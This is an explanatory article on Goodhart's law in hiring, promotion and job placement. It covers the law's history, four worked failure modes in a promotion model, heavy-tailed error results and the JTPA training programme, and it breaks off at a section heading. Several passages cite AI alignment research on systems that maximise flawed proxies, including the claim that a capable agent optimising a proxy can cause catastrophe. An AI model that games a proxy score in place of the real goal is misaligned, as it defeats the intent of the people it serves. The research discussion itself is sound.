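# Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law in hiring, promotion and job placement

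## Measures, goals and the origin of Goodhart's law

An employment office exists to get unemployed people into lasting work that suits them. Each month, its managers can count placements, the number of people who started a job. A placement counts the same whether the person stays ten years or leaves after two weeks, and whether the office found the job or the person would have found it anyway. The count is usually still a fair guide, since an office that places nobody is hardly helping anyone. But placements can rise without more people getting lasting, suitable work, especially when someone's pay or budget starts to depend on the count. Goodhart's law is the best-known name for this divergence between a measure and its purpose.

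The *true goal*, G, is what the organisation wants, and usually nobody can observe it directly when making a decision. For the office, it is lasting, suitable work. A *proxy*, M (for measure), is the quantity people count in its place, here placements. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* describes indicators in much the same way, as statistics that stand in for things nobody can measure directly. Placements printed in an annual report are only a proxy. They become a *proxy objective* once someone selects, pays or trains people (or machines) to increase the number.

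*Optimisation pressure* is the strength of the push towards a better score on a measure. Paying counsellors a small bonus per placement applies a little pressure, while firing the bottom tenth every quarter applies a lot. An employer applies more by taking the best of five hundred applicants on a test score than by taking the best of five, and an engineer applies more by training a model for longer on the same score. The phrase is common in writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. One forum post in that field, *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, describes Goodhart's law as the claim that a proxy stops being a good one when it "becomes the target of optimization pressure".

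The same proxy can help under mild pressure and do harm under strong pressure. Suppose an office places 100 people a year, and 60 of them are still in the job a year later. The manager introduces a small bonus per placement, and counsellors call more employers. Placements rise to 120, and 66 of those people are still in the job a year later. The manager then triples the bonus, and counsellors push people into whatever is open that week. Placements rise to 150, but the number still in the job a year later falls to 55. The first bonus worked, although the placement count overstated how well. The second fits a pattern described in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), in which a metric improves a system until people rely on it so heavily that relying on it more does nothing or does harm.

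### From a remark about money to a slogan

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to help control inflation. The money supply can be measured in several ways (cash alone, cash plus bank deposits and so on), and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who was then an adviser at the Bank of England, later described this in an encyclopedia entry on his own law, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Some loosening was no surprise after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that governments had picked as targets.

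At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The remark is now easiest to find in the reprint of his conference paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation rather than a theory.

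Luck can explain part of what Goodhart saw. Each country had picked the series with the best record so far, and the best of several records usually owes something to luck. The chosen series was therefore likely to worsen the most, even if no bank or borrower changed its behaviour. Goodhart puts more weight on people's reactions. He writes that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's point that people change what they do when a government changes its policy, so relationships estimated beforehand stop holding. Goodhart's entry also considers the authorities who set the target, whom Lucas's version leaves out. They want to show that they have met it, so they may alter their own conduct or ignore manipulation by the people they regulate, since they can still announce a manipulated result as a success.

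The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion independently and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), earlier than Goodhart. Campbell's law, as stated in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979), holds that the more weight a statistic carries in public decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell gave the example of police departments that judged themselves by clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the statistic inaccurate. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, which distorted the justice process itself. Campbell also described an employment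 office where rating staff by placements led them to concentrate on the people who were easiest to place.

Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal, and it was, but one anecdote offers a decent comparison. In Chicago, elaborate safeguards protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census, yet people distrusted the vote and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right. People had worked for years to corrupt the vote because it decided jobs, money and power, but until recently nobody had used the census for much.

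In 1975, the year of Goodhart's remark, the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. The paper collects cases in which an organisation rewards one thing and is then disappointed not to get another. For example, universities hope that professors will teach well, but reward them almost entirely for research. Kerr's problem differs from Goodhart's in that the rewarded behaviour can be a bad proxy from the start. The money supply had tracked income before anyone targeted it, whereas publications may never have been a good indication of teaching.

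Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. One of their examples is a police department, whose working goals may call for activities like "social work". If they are right, some of Kerr's follies are compromises, and critics of a proxy must first show that the organisation has a single true goal. That seems fair, but their argument doesn't justify cases where everyone agrees on B and nobody has got round to rewarding it.

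The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the spread of auditing in British universities. She was following Keith Hoskin, who had written something very close to it a year earlier. One of her examples was the upper second, the second-highest class of British degree. The more everybody expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

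Strathern's sentence is a much stronger claim than Goodhart's. Goodhart was describing what happens to a regularity between two quantities under control, and he qualified it with "tend to". In 1975 the money supply had stopped forecasting income, though it was no harder to add up. Strathern's slogan covers every measure and every target, so taken literally it leaves no room for a target that works. Neither wording implies that the goal itself gets worse, since M can stop tracking G while G stays the same. Manheim and Garrabrant suspect that people have stretched the term until its meaning is ambiguous. Goodhart still uses his own version. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) quotes the 1975 wording and applies it to prediction by computer. His version is better for judging a hiring test or a bonus scheme, because one can check whether M went with G before anyone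 aimed at M and whether it still does.

### Why organisations count the wrong thing on purpose

An employment office wants to place people in suitable jobs that last, but it mostly can't measure this directly. Whether a job lasts becomes clear only after years, and the office must set next year's budget now. Finding out is also expensive, because someone has to trace people who have moved, changed their number or lost interest in the office. People also disagree about what "suitable" means. For example, a laid-off machinist may want to hold out for work in her trade, while the ministry that pays her benefits would like her in any job by spring. Even when the outcome is good, the counsellor, the training college, the employer and the local economy all contributed to it, and nobody can say how much was due to the counsellor. Placements are easier to measure because each one has a date and is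 recorded under one counsellor's name.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites another reason for using numbers, from Michael Power's account of the "audit society": institutions that must justify themselves turn to formal indicators because outsiders can read them and managers can defend them. The paper also acknowledges that indicators can make decisions more consistent. This consistency matters in hiring and promotion, where the usual alternative to a number is a manager's opinion, which friendship and prejudice can influence. A score also gives rejected candidates something specific to dispute.

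An imperfect proxy may well be worth having. Campbell was pessimistic, but he thought achievement tests might be valuable indicators of how a school is doing under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence. They lose that value when the goal of teaching becomes the scores themselves.

How much harm an imperfect measure does also depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats M as the goal G plus a discrepancy and examines what happens at the highest values of M. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, as many measurement errors roughly do, the harm is slight because a higher M still goes with a higher G, though the gain in G is smaller than it appears. But if huge discrepancies, though rare, are more common than equally huge values of G, the highest scores are mostly due to error, and among the top scorers a higher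 M goes with a *lower* G. An office choosing among its counsellors could have either kind of proxy without knowing it, since the two can look alike in the middle of the range, where most of the data are.

### Selecting, paying and training

Organisations put a proxy to work in three ways, and it fails somewhat differently in each.

Employers use proxy measures to select people. For example, a firm that needs a team leader might promote whoever sold the most last year. If the staff didn't know that sales would decide the promotion, nobody will have manipulated their figures to win it, and the choice depends on how well sales predict leadership ability. The firm can still choose badly, because the person who ranks first on any measure owes part of that rank to luck. This kind of selection error is the mildest of the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish.

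Organisations also pay or rank people by the measure, and people respond. The response includes the extra effort the organisation hoped for, but also *gaming*, which means raising the measured result without advancing the true goal. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, point out that the word does not occur in Goodhart's original formulation. In their study, they use it only for conduct that bends the way people calculate a number without being clearly illegal or clearly for private gain. Their classic example is a Soviet cartoon, possibly apocryphal, of a nail factory that meets its annual target in tons, without misreporting anything, by making one gigantic nail. They also cite job-placement agencies that blur the line between new jobs and existing ones.

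Hood and Piotrowska also explain why gaming is so hard to see in the figures afterwards. Before the reward, staff had no reason to report anything but the true value. After it, any change in the reported number mixes a real change with the new reason to report generously, and the two periods are no longer comparable. If placements rise by a fifth in the year the bonus arrives, the placement figures alone cannot tell the manager how much of that is more people in work. It takes an outside check. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana in which the schools agreed to pay private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to particular test questions. An outside evaluator found them out. (The contractors replied that the agreed goal had been to improve scores on that test, and they had improved them.)

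The newest use of a proxy is to train a model on it. To build a program that scores job applicants, a developer needs a recorded outcome for each past applicant, such as whether the firm hired them or later promoted them. This outcome is called the *training label*. The program learns to predict the label, even where the label differs from merit. Other AI systems learn to maximise a score instead of predicting one. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well over a great many attempts, so it can put far more pressure on the score than any bonus scheme, even if no employee has a motive to raise it.

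But the people a model scores may have motives of their own, and Hennessy and Goodhart analyse this case. A statistician fits a formula to past cases that nobody had reason to doctor, publishes it, and applies it to new people who can doctor their data with some effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each certificate on a CV adds 3 points to the predicted score, and that padding the CV with *a* certificates takes effort equivalent to *a*²/2 points. The applicant's net gain is 3*a* − *a*²/2, which is largest at *a* = 3. So everyone adds three certificates, and every score rises by 9 points without anyone becoming better at the job. In general, if a certificate adds β points and the effort of padding is equivalent to *ca*²/2 points, applicants add β/*c* certificates and the score rises by β²/*c*, so the items that weigh most in the formula attract the most padding.

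The statistician who knows all this can correct the forecast by subtracting 9 points from everyone's score. But applicants keep padding, because anyone who stopped would fall 9 points behind an identical rival, so each puts in effort worth 4.5 points without gaining an advantage. The correction also depends on the statistician knowing how hard padding is and on it being equally hard for everyone. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by the economists Frankel and Kartik in which padding is harder for some people than for others, and the bias never goes away completely.

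## Four ways a measure fails, worked through on one promotion decision

CV padding is only one way a score can diverge from the quality an employer cares about. The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant listed four, which he named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and Manheim and Garrabrant later gave a simple model of each. All four can occur in a single promotion decision.

Suppose a firm wants to promote one of its 100 employees to manager. The true goal, G, is ability as a manager. Ability follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so about two-thirds of the employees fall between −1 and 1, and only two or three exceed 2. The firm cannot observe G, so it promotes whoever has the highest appraisal score, M. This score equals G plus noise from sources such as easy clients, a generous appraiser or a bad month. The noise follows the same bell curve and is independent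 of ability.

### Regressional: the best score includes good luck

Independent variances add up, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. To see how high the best of 100 scores will be, start with 100 draws from a bell curve of variance 1. Their expected maximum is

100 ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁹⁹ d*x*,

where φ(*x*) is the height of the curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the share of the curve below *x*. Any of the 100 draws may be the one that lands at *x*, and the other 99 must then fall below it. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula. The integral has to be worked out numerically, and the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts it at 2.508 for 100 draws. The firm's scores are √2 times as spread out, so its top score averages √2 × 2.508, or about 3.55.

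The winner's score of 3.55 is the sum of ability and noise. The firm sees only this sum, and the two parts have the same distribution, so the best estimate is that each contributes half. That gives the winner an expected ability of about 1.77. More generally, if ability has variance *a* and noise has variance *b*, expected ability is *a*/(*a* + *b*) times the score. Statisticians call this shrinkage *regression to the mean*.

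The most able of the 100 employees has an expected ability of 2.51, so the firm loses about 0.74 by relying on the score. A manager chosen at random would have an expected ability of 0, so using the score still achieves 71% of the gain that perfect knowledge of ability would bring. With equal variances, the chance that an employee is below average in ability equals the share of the score distribution above that employee's score. On average, 1/101 of the distribution lies above the highest of 100 scores, so the firm promotes someone of below-average ability only about once in 101 promotions.

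If the firm takes the 3.55 at face value, it will expect too much of the winner. Next year's score will contain new noise, so its expected value is 1.77. Colleagues may conclude that the promotion made her a worse employee, though nothing about her has changed. The economist Edward Lazear used the same arithmetic to explain why newly promoted people often disappoint.

The firm will also usually miss its ablest employee. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the correlation between score and ability must be about 0.91 for the top scorer in a group of 100 to have an even chance of being the ablest. The firm's correlation is 0.71, which is enough for an even chance in a group of only about six. This matters less than it may seem, because the firm needs a very good manager and doesn't need the single best one.

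Garrabrant recommends still choosing the top scorer, because nobody else has a higher expected ability, but discounting the score and looking for a measure that tracks the goal more closely. Averaging two years of appraisals with independent noise halves the noise variance and raises the winner's expected ability from 1.77 to 2.05. Averaging can't remove the problem entirely, and Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure.

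### Extremal: the relation changes at high scores

Now suppose there is no noise, and M measures how assertive an employee is. A little more assertiveness makes someone a better manager, but a great deal more makes them a bad one. Let ability be G = M − M²/10.

All the managers the firm has known scored between 0 and 1. In that range the squared term subtracts at most 0.1, so the straight line G = M fits the firm's records very well. At higher scores the line overestimates ability. For an employee with M = 2, it predicts 2, but the employee's ability is 1.6. Each extra point of M adds about 1 − M/5 to ability, so the curve flattens until it peaks at M = 5, where ability is 2.5, and then falls. At M = 10 ability is back to 0, the same as for someone with no assertiveness at all, but a firm using the straight line would predict 10 and expect the best manager in its history.

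A firm that only picks from its existing staff is unlikely to get that far. If the scores have the same spread as before, the top one is still about 3.55, which corresponds to an ability of 2.29. That ability is well below the 3.55 that the straight line predicts, but the score is still on the rising part of the curve. Only about one employee in 5,000 would score above 5, and even the top score among ten billion people would average about 9.1. Extreme scores become common when the firm starts to produce them, for example by paying a bonus for assertiveness or training everyone in it.

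Manheim and Garrabrant call this case "model insufficiency", since the firm has fitted too simple a line to too narrow a range. In their other extremal case, a change of regime, the relation between the measure and the goal changes beyond some threshold. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind is stronger than the instrument can withstand. In the firm, perhaps everyone who scores above 4 has inherited one enormous client. Below 4, ability might equal the score, and above 4 it might equal the score minus 4. An employee who scores 3.9 then has an ability of 3.9, and one who scores 4.1 has an ability of 0.1. The firm could not predict this drop from scores below 4, however carefully it fitted a curve to them.

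Garrabrant's remedy is to choose a high score, but not one far above the range in which the firm learned what scores mean. One method is *quantilisation*, picking at random from, say, the top tenth of candidates instead of taking the top scorer.

### Causal: raising the score without raising ability

Here the score is again the original one, M = G + noise. The firm notices that good managers have high appraisal scores, so it pays for coaching in how to do well at appraisals. The coaching raises everyone's score by five points without improving anyone's ability.

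The effect of the coaching depends on how the firm uses the score. Suppose the firm has a pass mark of 3 for entry to its management pool. Before the coaching, fewer than two employees in 100 passed on average, and their average ability was about 1.75. Afterwards about 92 pass, with an average ability of 0.11, so the pass mark has become almost worthless. But a firm that promotes the top scorer loses only the price of the coaching, because adding five points to every score leaves the order unchanged. The same person is promoted, with a score of about 8.55 and an expected ability of 1.77. The correlation between score and ability is still 0.71, so a personnel department that checked only the correlation would find nothing wrong.

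Manheim and Garrabrant class this as metric manipulation, and they describe two other causal failures. One occurs when an organisation acts on a shared cause of the measure and the goal. Suppose that experience raises both appraisal scores and managerial ability, that each also depends on its own separate factors, and that all the components have variance 1. The top scorer among 100 then has an expected ability of 1.77, as before. Now the firm puts everyone through a long rotation that brings their experience up to 2. Average ability rises to 2, but the remaining differences in score come entirely from factors unrelated to ability, so the top scorer is on average no better than anyone else. The firm gets a better manager than before but can no longer use the score to choose one. Coaching, by contrast, made the level of the score meaningless but left the ranking intact.

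The other failure comes from changing a step between the goal and the measure. Able employees may give clear presentations, which earn high scores. If the firm then gives everyone the same scripted presentation, scores no longer depend on ability, even though ability hasn't changed.

Garrabrant recommends choosing people by scores that nobody has altered or, if the firm wants to raise the scores, first checking that raising them also advances its goal. The firm could have checked this by coaching a random half of its staff and comparing how the two halves later performed as managers.

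### Adversarial: only some people raise their scores

This time the firm doesn't pay for coaching, but five ambitious employees buy it themselves. The coaching raises each one's score by five points but doesn't improve their ability. For now, we assume that the five are no better or worse than their colleagues.

The best of five draws from a bell curve averages 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score among the coached employees averages 5 + √2 × 1.163, or about 6.64. The top score among the other 95 averages about 3.52. One of the five coached employees wins about 997 times in 1,000. The winner's expected ability is 0.82, half of what the score would have been without coaching. That is less than half of 1.77, and no better than if the firm employed only those five people. If the firm still estimated ability by halving the score, as it learned to do before anyone was coached,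 it would expect an ability of 3.32.

The result can be worse than a lottery if the employees who buy coaching are the weaker ones, which may well happen because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If the five are on average one point below their colleagues in ability, the winner's expected ability is about −0.09, slightly below the −0.05 expected from drawing lots. The firm could restore the original ranking by coaching the other 95 as well, but everyone would then have spent time and money without changing their position, like applicants who all pad their CVs by the same amount.

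Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures by the source of the other party's motive. In a *cobra effect*, the organisation creates the motive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The five employees fit this case because the prospect of promotion gave them a reason to want a higher M. In *adversarial misalignment*, the other party already has aims of its own and exploits the way the organisation selects. For example, a department head who wants a friend promoted, and knows that the firm will take the top scorer, can assign that friend the easiest clients.

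Garrabrant offers little help against determined opponents. He suggests keeping the measure secret from the people it is used on, but doubts that this would work against very capable ones. Even if secrecy worked, employees couldn't challenge a score without knowing what went into it.

### Why the shape of the error matters

The reassuring result for plain noise relied on the noise following a bell curve, which makes very large errors almost impossible. Suppose that, for one employee in a thousand, the accounts department also mistakenly records an entire region's sales under that person's name. Any such windfall beats every score without one. The windfalls also vary so much in size that, if several people have one, the largest decides the promotion. Able and less able employees are equally likely to receive one.

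If nobody had a windfall, the firm promotes the same person as before. Otherwise it promotes whoever had the biggest windfall, and that person's expected ability is 0. Among 100 candidates, the chance that nobody had a windfall is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the winner's expected ability falls from 1.77 to 1.60. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of candidates.

| Number of candidates | Winner's expected ability, bell-curve noise only | Winner's expected ability, with rare windfalls |
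|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With bell-curve noise alone, a larger pool always helps, though each tenfold increase helps less than the one before. When there are also windfalls, the firm does best with one or two hundred candidates, and with 10,000 it does about as well as it would by choosing at random. A review of 100 employee records would probably not reveal this, since nine times out of ten it would include no windfalls.

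Quantilisation, here picking at random from the top tenth of scorers, gives an expected ability of about 1.2 for any pool of 100 or more, with or without windfalls. That is noticeably worse than promoting the top scorer when there are 100 candidates, but better when there are 1,000. Capping the score also helps. If the firm counts every score above 4 as 4 and picks at random among those who reach 4, the expected ability with 1,000 candidates rises from 0.84 to about 1.6.

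The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the two kinds of error behave differently. A very high score needs a lot of ability, a lot of error, or a fair amount of both. On a bell curve, each further step outward is much rarer than the last. Of the people at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% are also at least five above. The most likely way to reach a high total is therefore a fair amount of both. In the firm, a score of 8 made up of 4 points of ability and 4 of error is about nine million times as likely as one made up of 0 and 8, so a very high score is good evidence of high ability. But when quantities are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that their extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, a huge total usually has one huge component. If errors have the heavier tail, that component is the error.

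Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for an organisation that accepts everything above a threshold and keeps raising it, assuming that the error is independent of the goal. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected value of the goal eventually falls back to the average of the whole population, as it did for the firm with 10,000 candidates. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal grows without limit.

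An exponential error lies on the border between these cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* combines such an error with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Selection helps up to a certain score, beyond which it makes no difference because the correlation between M and G is exactly zero. The paper calls this a *weak* Goodhart effect, and calls the effect *strong* when further selection does harm. With a power-law error, a common heavy-tailed kind, the expected goal rises, then drops sharply and ends at the level of a random choice.

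That level is a floor as long as the errors are independent of the goal. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves as an exercise the proof that, under independence, selection never makes the expected goal worse than a random choice would. The firm can then lose everything it gained by selecting, but no more. Without independence, it can do much worse than choosing at random. The 2024 paper on value alignment constructs a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet harder selection drives the expected goal towards minus infinity, because extreme errors are more common where the goal is worse. The firm's equivalent would be a score that is right on average for every employee but whose rare, very large errors occur mostly among the worst ones.

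Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the independence assumption, and they define the possible outcomes more finely:

- *No Goodhart effect*: the proxy stays informative and the goal goes to its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero, but the goal still goes to its maximum.
- *Weak*: the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
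- *Strong*: the expected goal falls to its minimum.

The original promotion example is benign. Score and ability have a correlation of 0.71 across the whole staff. The correlation falls to about 0.30 in the top 1% of a large workforce, because the scores there are so close together that noise accounts for most of the differences in ability. But each extra point of score still adds half a point of expected ability, just as it does lower down. The labels have become confusing. The windfall example is strong by the 2024 definition, because harder selection does harm, but weak by the 2025 one, because ability falls to the average and not to the minimum.

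Their most surprising result concerns an error that tends to be large when the goal is small. In their example, the goal follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of zero, and the error follows a power law whose tail gets lighter as *b* increases. When the organisation accepts only scores above *m*, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*ᵇ⁻¹. Doubling the threshold divides it by 4 if *b* is 3 and by 16 if *b* is 5, so the goal shrinks faster when the tail is lighter. The example is artificial, but it shows that an employer who checks for heavy tails also needs to know who tends to get the large errors.

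A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the independence assumption. People usually choose a proxy because it works in ordinary circumstances, and worry that it will behave differently in unusual ones. Smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. That kind of error is closer to the extremal variant than to random noise. The post also says that independence fails in real life. I still think the independent case is useful, because it gives the most favourable conditions and the measure can fail even then.

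### How far is it safe to select?

For heavy-tailed errors, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives √(1/ρ² − 1) as a rough lower limit on the fraction to select, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, an organisation should select no less than about the top half. With 0.99, it can select as few as the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few appraisal systems come close to.

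The limit is much too strict for some kinds of error. At the firm's correlation of 0.71, it would rule out any selection, although the firm gains 1.77 points by taking the top 1% when the noise follows a bell curve. In the paper's own counterexample, where the goal is heavy-tailed too, the formula gives a limit of one in 256, but harm begins only at around one in four million. The formula is more useful as a warning that a high correlation across a whole population doesn't guarantee much about how well the measure works at the very top.

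A small simulation in the same paper illustrates this with a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have recently seen. The designers' measure underestimates how strongly those tastes shift. Across 100,000 candidate versions of the system, measured and true satisfaction were strongly correlated, at 0.8. Yet the version with the highest *measured* satisfaction had a true score of 986, while the version with the highest true satisfaction scored 56,539. The simulation shows how a modest mistake about people's reactions can produce the rare, enormous errors that make hard selection dangerous. The paper presents it as a suggestive toy model, not as evidence about real platforms, and the lesson for employers is similarly limited.

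Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because that would require knowing the tail of the error and therefore the true goal, which the developer could not write down in the first place. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves two related results for AI agents. The first is that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. The second, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law", is that if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, some proxy with the same limited information still improves on the present state of affairs.

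An employer is in a better position than AI developers are in Maier and colleagues' account, because it can watch how its new managers perform and compare top scorers with people promoted on slightly lower scores. But a firm that promotes five people a year would need decades to notice an error that affects one employee in a thousand. This is a reason to cap scores or check outliers by hand before any pattern appears.

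### Objections to the four categories

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post replying to Garrabrant, argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law. In Garrabrant's basketball example, height goes with ability, but the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good. The critic replies that seven-footers are better on average than people of 6 feet 3. Height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse at the top of the range. So it has not "ceased to be a good measure", as in Strathern's version of the law, and no regularity has collapsed, as in Goodhart's. The critic would use the term only for failures beyond the inevitable error of an imperfect correlation.

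The promotion example partly supports the critic. Each extra point of score raises expected ability by half a point at every level, so the regularity still holds after selection. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* gives another reason for leaving the case out. It counts something as a Goodhart failure only if the result disappoints people and they then see that they should have acted differently. The firm may be disappointed in the person it promoted, but after learning about regression to the mean it would promote the same person again. Manheim and Garrabrant admit in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and the others originally discussed.

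The heavy-tailed cases are the best reply. The windfall example is also just M = G + noise, with no curve, no coaching and nobody cheating, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* presents its results as being about the regressional variant. Yet in these cases the relation between score and ability breaks down under hard selection. A definition that excluded every regressional case would exclude these too. It seems better to keep the category and say which kind of noise is involved, since "regressional" covers both a harmless discount and a complete failure.

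The adversarial variant is closest to what Goodhart himself had in mind. His later model with Hennessy is about people who alter their own data, at some loss to themselves, because they know how someone will use it. But the critic also objects that this category is too broad, because it combines several ways of giving someone the wrong incentive. One is a reward that peaks in the wrong place, so that a person who maximises it perfectly does something nobody wanted. Another is a reward that peaks in the right place but gives people the wrong incentives on the way there. The critic's example is a tax of 10% on incomes up to some limit and 15% on the whole of any income above it. If the limit is $100,000, someone who earns exactly that keeps $90,000, and someone who earns $101,000 keeps $85,850. A third is corrupted information, as when executives with bonuses tied to reported earnings inflate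 the reports.

An employer could smooth out a bad step in a reward by redrawing the pay scale, but false reports call for an audit. Manheim agreed in the comments that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He also mentioned a later paper of his, which argues that every failure involving several parties is one of the single-party failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On this view, "adversarial" describes who caused the failure, and one of the other three labels describes how the measure broke.

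This also partly answers the critic's remaining objection, that nobody can show the categories don't overlap, because three are statistical and the fourth is about agents. They do overlap. The five employees who bought coaching are an adversarial case, because they acted for their own ends, and a causal one, because they raised their scores without improving their ability. The firm needs the causal description to see that the appraisal rewards something coaching can supply without ability, and the adversarial one to see that staff will look for the next such weakness once it has fixed this one.

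## Job placement as the target of a US training programme

In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), the American sociologist Peter Blau described a public employment agency whose interviewers matched job seekers with openings. Supervisors at first judged interviewers by how many interviews they held. Interviewers could raise that number by keeping every conversation short, and gained nothing by spending an afternoon looking for a job for one client. The agency later counted placements too, which gave interviewers a reason to find people work, but also to concentrate on clients who were easy to place, the problem that Campbell later cited. Some interviewers hid new openings from colleagues so they could fill them themselves. In the most competitive group, the interviewers who competed hardest made the most placements, but a neighbouring group whose members shared their openings filled a larger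 proportion of them.

Counting placements was still better than counting interviews, and Blau could not say how much the neglected clients had lost. A much larger American programme offers better evidence, because the government tested it in a randomised experiment while local agencies were earning awards for placements.

### What Congress wanted and what agencies counted

In 1982 Congress passed the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), which funded training for poor people and others who had serious difficulty finding work. More than 620 local agencies ran the programme and had wide discretion over whom to admit. According to *Curbing cream-skimming* (Courty, Kim and Marschke, 2008), the programme had a budget of about $4.1 billion in 1993 and took on 550,000 new participants, but agencies could serve only 1–3% of eligible people.

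The programme's true goal was to raise participants' employment and earnings over the long term and reduce their need for welfare. The act also required agencies to serve "those who can benefit from, and are most in need of, such opportunities". Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, point out that benefit and need are different. The two criteria could therefore conflict if the neediest applicants gained the least from an agency's courses.

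Nobody can observe a gain in earnings directly, because it depends on what the same person would have earned without the programme. An experiment can estimate the average gain, but the one on JTPA covered only 16 agencies, took seven years and by one estimate cost over $21 million. Managers needed faster, cheaper results, so the US Department of Labor used proxies, which *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) describes in detail. The most important in the early years was the proportion of leavers who were in work on the day the agency officially ended their enrolment. Others were the average hourly wage of those in work on that day, and the agency's spending divided by the number of people in work.

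Each agency had a target for each measure, and the states paid awards to agencies that beat their targets. The rules varied widely. In 1987 Indiana required an agency to meet every target to earn an award, Minnesota required five out of seven, and New Jersey ranked its agencies against one another. The average award that year equalled 7% of an agency's training budget, and the largest equalled 57%. Agencies had to spend most of the money on more training. Courty and Marschke report that up to 30% of an award could go to staff pay, although Heckman and colleagues state that awards could not fund bonuses. Managers also had other reasons to want awards, since a bigger budget meant more staff and more help for clients, and local politicians liked to boast about awards.

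The measures were averages, so an agency earned no extra credit for helping more people. An agency that cared only about its score would have enrolled only its most promising applicant and left the rest of its budget unspent. Mississippi evidently recognised this problem, because it paid part of its award money to agencies that had spent at least 85% of their budgets.

### Outcomes and gains

Suppose two people take the same course. Rosa lost her bookkeeping job last month and, without the course, would find another by the spring at $1,000 a month. Frank has not worked for three years and, without the course, would still be earning nothing by then. Both leave the course for jobs that pay $1,000 a month. The agency reports two placements, but only Frank got his job because of the course.

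Economists write *Y*₁ for what a person earns with the programme and *Y*₀ for what the same person would earn without it. The programme's *impact* is the difference, *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, which is $1,000 − $1,000 = $0 for Rosa and $1,000 − $0 = $1,000 for Frank. The placement count depends only on the *level*, *Y*₁, which is the same for both.

Now suppose the agency has one place left, and Frank would have only an even chance of finding work after the course. Enrolling Rosa would add one placement but no earnings, while enrolling Frank would add half a placement on average, and $500 a month in earnings. An agency that wants an award would therefore enrol Rosa.

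But the agency's choice could also be right. If the course taught Rosa a new accounting system and raised her pay to $1,600, she would gain $600 a month, more than the $500 Frank can expect. Choosing people by their likely level does harm only if those with high levels tend to gain less than others. Whether they do depends on the programme and can only be determined from data.

### Do placements predict lasting gains?

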